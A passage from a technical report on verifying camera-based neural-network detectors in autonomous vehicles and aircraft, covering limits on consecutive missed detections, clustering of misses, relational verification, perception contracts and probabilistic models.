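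*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses a continuous-time version of this model to design an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Continuous time is useful because the average gap in detection is measured in seconds, so it stays the same when the frame rate changes. The design assumes that the rates of losing and regaining an object are known in advance, which the paper describes as a limitation because the rates may vary with weather, traffic and light.

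#### Different rates for different objects

Even if misses are independent within each encounter, the calculation can be wrong when the miss rate varies between signs. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of frames for half of the signs and 18 per cent for the other half, perhaps because those signs are in shadow. Its average miss rate is still 10 per cent. The system almost never fails to confirm a sign in the first group, but it fails for 21 in 10,000 in the second. The overall failure rate is about 10 in 10,000, which is five times the target, while the formula gives only 0.5 in 10,000 when it uses the average miss rate.

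Separate calculations for different conditions, such as the crowded and uncrowded scenes, reduce this error only if the engineers know which conditions matter and have enough frames from each.

The most extreme case is an object that the detector never recognises. If this happens with one car in 1,000, those cars alone exceed Salay and colleagues' bound of 1 in 10,000 tenfold. The problem would be hard to see in the average miss rate, which would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, much less than the 1.5 points added as a margin for uncrowded scenes.

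#### A limit without independence

Each block in which the aircraft's system fails to confirm the sign contains at least seven misses. If the miss rate per frame is p, the average block contains 12p misses, so the share of failed blocks is at most 12p/7, however the misses are grouped. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average.

At a miss rate of 0.1, this limit allows up to 17 per cent of blocks to fail. To guarantee the target of 2 in 10,000, the miss rate must be below 0.00012, or one frame in 8,600. For the stopped car, the limit is 55p/14, so guaranteeing 1 in 10,000 requires a miss rate below one frame in 39,000.

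Few detectors could meet such limits, and real misses are unlikely to be grouped in the worst possible way. An engineer who wants to allow a higher rate therefore needs evidence about how misses are grouped. Without that evidence, the engineer could assume that misses are independent, but this raises the permitted rate for the aircraft by a factor of about 1,000.

### How much detectors' misses cluster

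The tests of SMIRK provide some evidence, although only from a simulator. Borg and colleagues counted misses in single images and in overlapping windows of five frames, and comparing the two counts shows how far the misses were from independent. The figures below are for pedestrians within 80 metres in the final verification data, both for the detector alone and for the detector combined with SMIRK's second network, which rejects unfamiliar images.

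| | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 210 of 152,186 | 2,972 of 152,186 |
| Miss rate | 0.14 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Failing windows expected if misses were independent | 3 | 560 |
| Failing windows observed | 201 | 3,499 |
| Share of windows that failed | 0.13 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

The detector alone produced about 70 times as many failing windows as independent misses would have, and the complete system about six times as many. The detector still met the five-frame rule easily because its miss rate, p, was so low. By the same counting argument as for the aircraft, at most 5p/2 of the windows can fail, which is about 0.35 per cent for this detector and well under the permitted 1 per cent.

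With the second network, the system failed in 2.3 per cent of windows, although the written requirement allows only 1 per cent. Borg and colleagues still report that the system passed, because their test tables use a limit of 3 per cent. They do not explain why the two limits differ.

The verification images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. The second network caused the additional misses by rejecting 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. If he appeared in a third of the close images, the complete system missed him in about 9 per cent of the close images that show him, which is above the 7 per cent limit, although the average for all three people was only 3.2 per cent.

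Partly hidden pedestrians also caused misses to cluster. In the data the developers used for their own tests, 169 of the detector's 191 misses occurred in 778 of the 139,526 images, and all 778 showed a partly hidden pedestrian.

These counts do not show how long the gaps were. The 201 failing windows could have come from about 50 separate pairs of missed frames, each causing four windows to fail, or from four gaps of 48 frames, almost five seconds each. The first pattern would be harmless for most vehicles, but the second could be fatal.

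*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an object that BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar data, failed to report for about 16 seconds while the vehicle and the object were approaching each other. Even at only two frames per second, that would be 32 consecutive misses. If a detector missed each frame independently with probability one half, the chance of it missing all 32 would be about 1 in 4 billion. This single case shows that independence can fail badly, but not how often it does. To set the parameters of a two-state model, an engineer would need the lengths of many such gaps, recorded separately for different objects and conditions.

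### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai's calculation treats misses as independent, although the aircraft's images are correlated. He defends this with two arguments. First, he uses independence only to set the requirements, and engineers must then verify the system with realistic, correlated images. Second, random misses lie between the best case, in which every output is correct, and the worst, in which every output is wrong. He concludes that any detector that meets requirements derived from random misses will also meet the safety target.

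The second argument does not work for the per-frame miss rate. The best and worst cases differ in how many frames the detector misses, but clustering can change how misses are distributed without changing their number. Suppose a detector recognises nine out of ten signs in every frame and the tenth in none, perhaps because its paint has faded. Its miss rate of 0.1 meets the per-frame requirement, but the system fails to alert the crew to one sign in ten, 500 times as often as the target allows.

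The per-frame limit can also rule out a safe detector. If a detector missed every second frame, each block of 12 would contain six hits, so the system would confirm every sign. The detector's miss rate of 0.5 would still be five times the limit.

The first argument is stronger, because Pai's requirements include the safety target itself, which is that the system must miss a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The detector that never recognises the tenth sign would fail this requirement if tested on whole approaches to many different signs. The per-frame limit is still useful to developers, who can check it quickly after each round of training, but meeting it is not evidence that the aircraft is safe. To show that it is, engineers must verify the safety target on whole approaches, which takes far more recordings than testing on single images.

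Salay and colleagues cannot defend their calculation in the same way, because they use independence to predict how often the vehicle will crash, and that prediction is wrong if misses cluster. For unusual cars, where they expect repeated misses, they propose a separate formula as future work.

Such a formula could calculate the additional risk by multiplying the share of unusual cars by the chance that the detector misses one for long enough to cause a collision. If 1 car in 100 is unusual and the detector misses 1 in 20 of those throughout the encounter, the additional risk is 5 in 10,000, five times the original bound. To estimate these two numbers, engineers have to count cars instead of frames. The 1,479 uncrowded frames may show far fewer than 1,479 different cars, and only a few of those are likely to be unusual.

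## Why a property of one input cannot state the requirement

Verifying a safety target on whole approaches takes a very large number of recordings, so a mathematical proof would be attractive. Neural network verifiers produce proofs, but only for questions in a certain form. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual form as:

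∀x: P(x) → Q(f(x))

A single-input property requires the network's output f(x) to satisfy a condition Q for every input x that satisfies a condition P. In the earlier query about changes in light, P describes the brighter and darker versions of one image, and Q requires a detection score above 0.5.

A gap limit instead requires that, for every sequence of images x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that the sensor can record during an encounter, the detector never misses the object in K consecutive frames. In the stopped-car example without a tracker, K is five, because the vehicle can still avoid hitting the car after four consecutive misses but not after five.

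### What the single-input form leaves out

A two-frame example shows that a property of one input cannot express a requirement on a sequence. If H is a hit and M is a miss, the rule "never two misses in a row" accepts H H, H M and M H and rejects only M M. A single-input property applies the same test to each frame separately, so only four rules are possible, and none of them rejects only M M.

| A miss in frame 1 | A miss in frame 2 | Strips that pass |
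|---|---|---|
| forbidden | forbidden | H H |
| allowed | forbidden | H H, M H |
| forbidden | allowed | H H, H M |
| allowed | allowed | H H, H M, M H, M M |

Each of the first three rules rejects at least one safe strip, and the fourth accepts the dangerous one. The requirement depends on a count over several outputs, but Q applies to only one.

A property of one input also omits the tracker's state. The stopped-car tracker keeps the car's track after a first miss but deletes it at the ninth consecutive miss. The detector's output may be identical in both frames, so no condition on that output can distinguish the harmless miss from the harmful one.

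Finally, P describes a set of images but not the order in which they can occur. If P covers every image of a stopped car between 5 and 35 metres away, it covers each frame of a normal approach, but also each frame of a sequence in which the car jumps from 30 metres to 8 metres and back. Five misses in a row are possible only if the missed images can follow one another in the real world.

Even for single images, P is hard to write. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied networks that process camera images for automated driving. They found it difficult to describe the relevant inputs as constraints, so they trained an additional component to recognise them. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) similarly uses trained networks to represent conditions that engineers cannot easily write as formulas. In both cases, the value of the proof depends on how accurately the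 trained component represents the intended condition.

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a network that imitates human perception. A specification for the whole vehicle is easier to write. Their rule for an emergency brake, in the notation used earlier, is □(vehicle moving → distance to obstacle > Δ), where Δ is the minimum safe distance.

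This rule refers to time, but it applies to the vehicle and not to the detector. Seshia and colleagues had previously used such a rule to derive constraints on a network's input images. They describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. They recommend temporal logic for networks with memory, such as recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next. A frame-by-frame detector has no memory, but its outputs still need a temporal requirement because the tracker that receives them has memory.

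### Requiring a hit in every frame

An engineer could avoid the problem by choosing the strictest rule in the table, which forbids every miss. If the detector reports the car in every possible image of it, it can never miss the car five times in a row. A single-input property can express this rule, and proving it would be more than enough.

The strict rule rejects detectors that are good enough. The network in the stopped-car study missed the car in about 5 per cent of uncrowded frames, so it fails the rule even without any disturbance, although the vehicle can tolerate any single miss.

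For the same reason, a counterexample on one frame shows only that the detector can miss the car in that frame, not that the vehicle is unsafe. To cause a collision in a system without a tracker, the detector would also have to miss the car in at least four neighbouring frames, and the misses would have to come when the lost braking matters. Seshia and colleagues argue more generally that some misclassifications matter more than others, and that analyses of a network need to account for the system around it.

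### Independent disturbances

Single-frame proofs can still establish a gap limit exactly for a recorded sequence if the disturbances in different frames are independent. Suppose an engineer has a recording of n frames. For each frame t, the set Bₜ contains the recorded image and every disturbed version the engineer wants to consider, such as all versions with sensor noise up to a certain strength. Independence means that any image in B₁ may be followed by any image in B₂, and so on. A frame is vulnerable if the detector misses the object in at least one image in its set.

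The detector can then miss the object in all K frames of a window exactly when all K frames are vulnerable. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose the detector misses the object throughout some permitted sequence of K images. Each of these images belongs to the set for its frame, so every frame in the window is vulnerable.
2. Suppose every frame in the window is vulnerable. For each frame, choose an image from its set in which the detector misses the object. Because the disturbances are independent, these K images form a permitted sequence. Because the detector has no memory, its output for each image does not depend on the others, so it misses the object in all K.

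The gap limit therefore holds for every disturbed version of the recording exactly when each window of K frames contains at least one frame that is not vulnerable. A verifier can establish this by examining each frame separately.

Suppose a sequence has five frames and the rule is "never two misses in a row". The verifier proves that frames 1, 3 and 5 are safe, meaning that the detector finds the car in every permitted version of them. It proves nothing about frames 2 and 4. In the worst case the detector misses the car in both, and the sequence is hit, miss, hit, miss, hit. No two misses are adjacent, so the rule holds.

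Three proofs are more than this example needs. Proving only frames 2 and 4 would give M H M H M, which also passes. In general, if the engineer can choose which frames to prove, a recording of n frames needs at least n/K proofs, rounded down. For the stopped car's 55 frames and K = 5, that is 11 proofs instead of the 55 needed to prove a hit in every frame. The 11 could be, for instance, frames 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 55.

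The same method works for window rules and deadlines. The engineer marks each unproved frame as a miss and applies the rule to the resulting strip. This is valid because adding misses can never make a failing strip pass one of these rules. The number of frames that must be proved depends on the rule. The strip H M H M H fails "at most one miss in any five frames", which requires at least four proved frames in every five-frame window.

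Counting a frame as a miss when the verifier runs out of time is cautious, so a passing strip still proves that the rule holds. But a failing strip doesn't show that a dangerous run of misses is possible unless the verifier found a counterexample for every frame in that run.

### Shared disturbances

Many disturbances affect consecutive frames in the same way. Dirt on the lens stays in place, and a wrong exposure setting may brighten every image. Even if each frame is vulnerable to some disturbance, there may be no single shared disturbance that causes the detector to miss in every frame.

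A simple detector shows why. It receives only the average brightness x of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes the score 0.3 − |x − 0.5|. A score of zero or more is a hit, so the detector finds the car when the brightness is from 0.2 to 0.8 and misses it in darker or brighter images. In frame 1, the car stands in the shadow of a bridge and the brightness is 0.25. In frame 2, the scene is in sunlight and the brightness is 0.75. An exposure error adds the same amount d, between −0.1 and +0.1, to both brightness values.

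| Exposure error d | Brightness of frame 1 | Brightness of frame 2 | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | M H |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | H H |
| +0.10 | 0.35 | 0.85 | H M |

The detector misses the car in frame 1 only if d is below −0.05, and in frame 2 only if d is above +0.05. It can miss the car in either frame, but no value of d satisfies both conditions, so it never misses the car twice in a row. If each frame had its own independent error, errors of −0.1 in frame 1 and +0.1 in frame 2 would produce two misses.

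The two cases differ in the order of "for every" and "there is":

- Independent disturbances: for every frame t in the window, there is a disturbance dₜ that causes a miss.
- Shared disturbance: there is a single disturbance d that causes a miss in every frame t in the window.

The second statement implies the first, but not vice versa. So if each window contains a proved frame, the gap limit also holds for shared disturbances. If a window contains no proved frame, the limit may still hold, but checking the frames separately cannot show whether it does. Real recordings usually combine both kinds of disturbance, such as a dirty lens and random sensor noise. Single-frame proofs are still sufficient if each set Bₜ includes the combined effect.

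Assuming independence could make the calculated miss rate too optimistic, but it makes the proof harder. A proof must cover every permitted combination of disturbances, however unlikely, and assuming independence permits more combinations.

### What the standard input format allows

To prove a gap limit under a shared disturbance, a verifier has to consider several frames together. One way is to treat K images as one large input and run an identical copy of the detector on each. "At least one of the K outputs is a hit" is then a single-input property of the combined network, so Q can include the count over several outputs. The engineer still has to describe which groups of K images can occur.

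The input format of existing tools determines whether an engineer can put this question to them. Most verifiers read the network from a file in the ONNX format and the property from a file in the VNN-LIB language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 of the language assumed one network with a single input and a single output. Engineers who needed several copies of a network had to merge them into one ONNX file. The verifier then could not reuse its analysis of one copy for the others, and it examined a different file from the one that would run in the vehicle.

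Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. It allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs for each network, and conditions that relate them to one another. An "equal-to" line marks two declarations as copies of the same network. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the example of the bridge could look like this:

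```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B real [1])
  (declare-output T real [1]))
(assert (>= A[0] 0.15))
(assert (<= A[0] 0.35))
(assert (== (- B[0] A[0]) 0.5))
(assert (< S[0] 0.0))
(assert (< T[0] 0.0))
```

A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, here two misses in a row. A and B are the brightness values of the two frames, and S and T are their scores. The first two conditions limit the exposure error in frame 1. The third keeps the brightness difference at its original 0.5, so the error is the same in both frames. The last two require both scores to be misses. No values satisfy all five conditions, so the rule holds. If the engineer replaced the third condition with a separate range of 0.65 to 0.85 for B, the errors would be independent, and the verifier could return A = 0.15 and B = 0.85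 as a counterexample.

The word "real" lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers, although the network will run with rounded ones. Roy and colleagues warn that the result may then be wrong because of numerical imprecision, which matters most when a score is close to the threshold.

Version 2.0 can therefore express a gap limit over a fixed number of frames, but it has no temporal operators, and the list of networks in a query is finite, so the engineer has to write out each copy. For the stopped car's 55 frames and K = 5, this takes 51 queries, one per window, with five copies in each. Window rules are harder to write because the language cannot count misses directly. Any two missed frames in a window violate "at most one miss in any five frames", which gives ten alternatives. For "at most four misses in any 17 frames", there are again 6,188 alternatives.

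The language also cannot describe a program such as a tracker. An engineer has to translate the tracker's rules by hand into conditions on the detector's outputs, or build a network that behaves the same way.

The query grows with the number of frames. Even the small object detector in the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, takes 8,112 numbers per image, so five copies of it, one per frame, would take 40,560. To state that the detector misses an object, the query must also rule out a good enough detection in each of the detector's 845 boxes, or 4,225 boxes over five frames.

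#### The competition's benchmarks

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on 25 benchmarks, all of which predate version 2.0 of the format. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in both the old version and the new one, so engineers can still express each of them as a question about a single network.

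Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track exist only in version 2.0. They contain 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, where an instance is one property of a network to be checked within a time limit. Two of the four are based on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs and 300 neurons each. The verifier α,β-CROWN scored highest on every extended benchmark, so at least one tool can process the new kind of query. But tools are not required to accept queries about more than one network, and success with five inputs does not show that a verifier could handle several camera images.

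None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe sets a limit on consecutive misses. The object-detection benchmark has 72 separate instances, each about one image. If the images were consecutive frames, an engineer could combine the results using the method for independent disturbances. Another benchmark uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a sequence of sensor readings taken over time. But each network receives all the readings as one input and produces one estimate, so the property does not concern the order of several outputs.

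### Recorded frames and unseen drives

A proof about a recorded sequence covers only the sets Bₜ around its frames. On another drive, the stopped car may have a different shape, stand at a different angle or be partly hidden by a cyclist. The proof does not cover these changes, because they are not small amounts of noise added to a recorded image.

Even the next frame of the same drive usually lies outside the set around the previous frame. As the vehicle approaches, the edge of the stopped car moves across the image. A pixel that showed grey road may now show white paint, which could change its value by 0.5 or more. A proof for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel does not cover a change that large, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two images.

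One of the competition's benchmarks includes camera movement directly. Its networks recognise indoor objects, and the camera moves by up to 0.00001 metres in either direction along one axis. The vehicle in the stopped-car case travels 1.1 metres between frames. Covering that distance would take about 55,000 such ranges placed end to end, even for a single scene and movement in a straight line.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, engineers usually use a small region around each known example because, in most cases, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs that a network will encounter in operation. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) notes that such regions may not contain any of the test data, let alone data that nobody has collected yet. Adding more recordings adds more regions but does not show how much of the traffic they cover.

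#### A proved radius is not a miss rate

A verification result is often a radius, the largest change per pixel for which the verifier can prove the output correct. An engineer cannot use this radius in place of the per-frame miss rate, because it applies to one image and does not measure how often the detector misses objects. A detector could have a large radius around nine images out of ten and still miss the object in the tenth, even when that image is unaltered.

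The share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness does not give the network's miss rate. Ladner and colleagues report that a network that sorts small images into ten classes classified 83.54 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66.04 per cent of the test images, a verifier also proved that the class stays correct if each pixel changes by up to 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Counting the remaining 34 per cent as errors would roughly double the measured error rate of 16.5 per cent. For some of these images, a small change to the pixels leads to a wrong class, but that change might almost never occur in practice. For 6.58 per cent of all test images, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer.

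Seshia and colleagues mention adversarial frequency, which looks more like a rate because it measures how often a network fails to be robust around its inputs. For a detector, it would be the share of frames with at least one harmful disturbance nearby, however rare that disturbance is. If a harmful noise pattern exists for every frame but occurs once in a billion images, the adversarial frequency is 100 per cent even though noise causes almost no misses. The opposite error is also possible, because a detector can be robust around every test image and still miss a type of car missing from the test set.

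## Ways to prove a sequence requirement with a network in the loop

Proofs about single frames cannot use the fact that dirt on the lens affects every frame in the same way, and they do not cover images from the next drive. Researchers have tried to address these problems by analysing several copies of the network together, adding a model of the camera, replacing the network with a rule or a table of probabilities, or verifying networks that process several frames at once. None of the studies described here proves a limit on consecutive misses for a full-size detector in real traffic.

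### Several copies under one disturbance

Relational verification proves properties that connect several runs of the same network. An engineer can apply it to the K copies of the detector described earlier to show that, for every permitted shared disturbance δ, at least one copy still detects the object.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, turn this question into a linear programme, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. For each frame i, a verifier first finds a linear function of the disturbed image that never exceeds the detector's score, measured so that zero is the threshold. The programme then looks for the smallest t for which some δ satisfies:

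Lᵢᵀ(xᵢ + δ) + bᵢ ≤ t for every frame i, and |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

Here xᵢ is the recorded image, Lᵢ and bᵢ define the linear function, and ε is the largest permitted change per pixel. If the smallest t is zero or more, no shared disturbance can push all K scores below the threshold.

The earlier bridge example shows why this can work when separate proofs fail. If the exposure error is d, the score is 0.05 + d in the shaded frame and 0.05 − d in the sunlit one. The two scores always average 0.05, so they cannot both be negative. The programme finds a smallest t of 0.05, which proves the rule.

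For a real network, the linear functions lie below the true scores, and a verifier can choose them in many ways. Banerjee and Singh adjust them for all the images together. In their tests on pairs of images with four networks, functions adjusted separately for each image could not rule out a disturbance that defeats both images, but functions adjusted together could in all four cases.

The program RACoon also calculates how many images in a set must still be classified correctly when any one disturbance is applied to all of them. This corresponds to a window rule. The table shows some results for sets of 20 handwritten digits or ten small colour photographs, averaged over ten random selections.

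| Images and network | Largest change per pixel | Proved correct when analysed separately | Proved correct by RACoon | RACoon's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits, small network | 0.13 | 74.5% | 89.0% | 2.0 s |
| 20 digits, larger network | 0.20 | 81.5% | 91.5% | 7.6 s |
| 10 photographs, small network | 6/255 | 17.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 s |
| 10 photographs, larger network | 3/255 | 17.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 s |

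In the first row, analysing the digits separately allows for about five misses in 20 images, while analysing them together allows for about two. The main obstacle is the size of the network rather than the number of frames. RACoon handled 50 digits in under 16 seconds, and the stopped-car example without a tracker needs only five copies, but RACoon does not scale to networks trained on large image collections such as ImageNet.

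Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on consecutive video frames. Banerjee and Singh picked still images at random, but the method also allows images from a single drive. A test on video would need a realistic disturbance. RACoon adds the same amount to a given pixel in every image, whereas dirt on a lens darkens a bright pixel more than a dark one. An engineer could instead multiply each pixel by a fixed dimming factor. The constraints would stay linear, so the same kind of programme could solve the problem.

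A more recent paper, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), proves that whenever two inputs differ by at most a set amount, the outputs also differ by at most a set amount. Its program, SABRE, tracks the difference between the two runs at each neuron. If the resulting limits are too loose, SABRE splits the problem into cases according to whether one of these differences is positive or negative. It outperformed earlier methods on 817 problems, including some with traffic signs.

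Some proofs bound how much a network's score can change between two inputs that differ only slightly. If the inputs were successive frames, such a proof would limit how far the score could fall from one frame to the next. For example, if a car's score were 0.2 above the detection threshold and could change by at most 0.15, the network would also detect the car in the next frame. But successive frames of an approaching car usually differ too much at the car's edges for such a proof to apply.

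*veriFIRE* (2026) reports related proofs for an industrial wildfire detector. The verifier settled all 2,011 queries about how the output changes as a fire becomes more intense within five minutes, while queries about blurred images were much harder. If the detection score never falls as intensity rises, and nothing else changes during an encounter, the detector cannot lose a growing fire after first finding it. This simple argument does not apply to an approaching car, because its angle, background and lighting change along with its size.

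### A model of the camera

To prove a requirement for unrecorded approaches, an engineer needs a function that gives the possible camera images for each position of the vehicle. For simple scenes, geometry can provide one. In a pinhole camera model, an object of width W at distance d appears fW/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 60 pixels wide at 30 metres and about 62 pixels wide one frame later, at 28.9 metres. Because the formula ties each image to the vehicle's motion, it excludes sequences in which the car jumps back and forth.

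Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) used this kind of geometry to verify a network that lands an aircraft. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note that the method does not scale to large networks. They add that a related method for camera-based vehicles covers only one scene and one camera model.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network, called a generator. The generator learns from example images to produce an image from a given position and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that change the appearance of the scene. Connecting the generator to the controller creates a single network whose input is a handful of numbers instead of thousands of pixels, which verifiers can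 handle much more easily.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, added the vehicle's motion to this combined network. If x is the vehicle's state, z the latent variables, G the generator, C the controller and D the motion, one step is:

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ, C(G(xₖ, zₖ)))

Unrolling substitutes this formula into itself to get the state after two or three steps. The verifier then analyses these steps together as one larger network.

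#### Why one step at a time fails

One test case is emergency braking in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s. Cai and colleagues divided the possible distances and speeds into a 100-by-100 grid of cells. After each calculation, the method rounds the result up to whole cells.

This rounding can make a nearly stationary vehicle appear to move quickly. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, and a vehicle moving at less than 0.3 m/s travels less than 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds. If it starts close enough to the edge of its cell, it enters the next one, and the calculation must then allow for it being anywhere in that cell. In the calculation, the vehicle can therefore advance a whole cell at every step, which is 12 m/s, and eventually reach the obstacle.

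Unrolling reduces the error because the method rounds less often. A slower control rate also reduces the error, since the vehicle moves further in each step. The table shows the results for a convolutional controller.

| | 20 steps per second | 10 steps per second | 5 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe, one step at a time | 0 | 390 | 2,859 |
| Cells proved safe, two steps together | 384 | 2,892 | 5,883 |
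| Cells proved safe, three steps together | 2,669 | 5,739 | 6,035 |
| Cells where simulation found a collision | 3,463 | 3,521 | 3,617 |
| Cells left undecided | 3,868 | 740 | 348 |

The slower controller performs slightly worse but is much easier to verify. Even so, the three-step analysis at ten steps per second took 374 hours of computing on graphics processors. For a transformer controller it took 3,609 hours, or about 150 days on one machine. Both analyses used images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

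For the cells it covers, the proof shows that the vehicle stops before a collision, so it needs no separate gap limit. However, the system has no tracker, and its network estimates the distance to the obstacle instead of reporting hits and misses. A tracker's estimates of position and speed would add two dimensions to the grid. With 100 divisions in each, the grid would grow from 10,000 cells to 100 million.

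#### Generated and real images

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) write in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established method for modelling the wide range of real images a system might encounter.

In the braking case, the proof covers many distances and speeds but almost no variation in the scene's appearance. It limits each of the generator's four latent variables to between −0.01 and +0.01, but the published design lists them as standard normal random numbers. All four would fall within those limits in about one of every 250 million random draws.

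Within these limits, the latent variables can change freely from one step to the next, so the proof also covers sequences whose appearance flickers between frames. This makes the proof harder than necessary but not unsafe.

### A rule in place of the network

Instead of modelling the camera, engineers can specify which outputs the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. Hsieh, Astorga, Mitra and others have developed this idea as perception contracts. A contract M gives a set of permitted outputs for each state x of the vehicle. The perception system h satisfies the contract if:

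h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x and environment e covered by the contract

The engineer then proves that the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted outputs the controller receives. This part of the proof does not involve the network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that engineers use recorded inputs and outputs to check whether the network satisfies the contract, because the perception system and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof.

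*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied the method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The aircraft model has six dimensions and the drone model has 12, compared with two in the braking case. The analysis can also identify conditions in which the system may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

Like a single-input property, a contract that depends only on the current state cannot express a gap limit, because it either allows or forbids a miss in a given state, regardless of what came before. A rule that allows two misses in a row but not three must also depend on earlier outputs.

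#### An automaton for three consecutive misses

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate such a rule from a model of the controller and the vehicle. Suppose a vehicle can survive two consecutive misses but not three. Its model could have these states:

| State | Next state after a hit | Next state after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| A: no current gap | A | B |
| B: one miss | A | C |
| C: two misses in a row | A | D |
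| D: too late to stop | collision | collision |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Allow the detector to produce any output in any state, and mark the collision as an error.
2. Work backwards from the error along steps that the detector cannot influence. In state D, a collision follows whatever the detector reports, so D is also an error.
3. Merge states that the detector's outputs cannot distinguish. If any of the merged states leads to an error on some output, forbid that output in the merged state. In this example there is nothing to merge.
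4. Delete the error states and all transitions that lead to them.

States A, B and C remain, and C now allows only a hit. The automaton accepts exactly the strips without three consecutive misses.

Păsăreanu and colleagues call this the weakest assumption because it forbids only sequences that would make the vehicle unsafe. A rule of at most one miss in any three frames would also keep the vehicle safe, but it would reject the harmless strip M M H.

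The third step matters when the detector's outputs do not fully determine the situation. Suppose two consecutive misses cause a collision on a wet road but not on a dry one. After one miss, the vehicle is in state B, and the outputs are the same whether the road is wet or dry. A rule that refers only to the outputs must therefore forbid a second miss even on dry roads. If the rule can also refer to the state of the road, it can permit two misses when the road is dry.

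#### From the automaton to single images

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the method on a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

Dividing the distances and headings into three ranges each gave nine possible outputs. The model of the controller and the aircraft then had 99 states, and the calculation produced a rule with seven states in less than 0.1 seconds. With 303 possible outputs, the model had 92,709 states, the rule had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because the calculation does not include the network.

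The same method can produce requirements for single images. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and heading more than about 12 degrees to the right, three of the network's nine outputs are acceptable. For example, the network may wrongly report that the aircraft is near the centre line if it still reports the heading correctly. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that meets all such requirements also satisfies the automaton. Engineers can therefore test the network on images that do not form a sequence.

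For a gap limit, this conversion would rule out most of the permitted misses. An image of a stopped car shows how far away the car is, but not how many times the detector has just missed it. The detector could have missed the car twice just before a frame at almost any distance, so under these requirements it would have to detect the car at almost every distance.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the automaton, because nobody can model the sensor and its environment precisely. They propose checking the network's outputs during operation instead. For a recorded drive, however, an engineer could use single-frame proofs or several copies of the network to show that the automaton accepts every permitted strip, and therefore that the network meets the requirement for that drive.

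### Probabilities in place of the network

A rule specifies which sequences are permitted, but not how likely each one is. To calculate how often a system will fail, engineers can replace the network with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each output in each true state. From 2021 onwards, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray combined such tables with models of the vehicle to calculate the probability that a temporal formula holds.

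Păsăreanu and colleagues built a similar model of TaxiNet from 11,108 images. Its probabilities for the aircraft's position are:

| True position | Estimated left | Estimated centre | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the centre line | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| Near the centre line | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| Right of the centre line | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |

They gave these probabilities to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability that a randomly changing system reaches a given state. They used it to calculate the probability that the network's outputs would eventually break the generated rule. This probability rose towards 1 as the taxiing time increased, but more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

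#### Where independence enters

The calculation can be followed by hand for the automaton with states A, B and C. Suppose the detector misses the object with probability 0.1 in every state, and let a, b and c be the probabilities of being in the three states after some frame. After the next frame they are:

- a′ = 0.9(a + b + c)
- b′ = 0.1a
- c′ = 0.1b

The probability of a third consecutive miss in that frame is 0.1c. If the stopped-car encounter starts in state A, this probability adds up to 4.7 per cent over the 55 frames.

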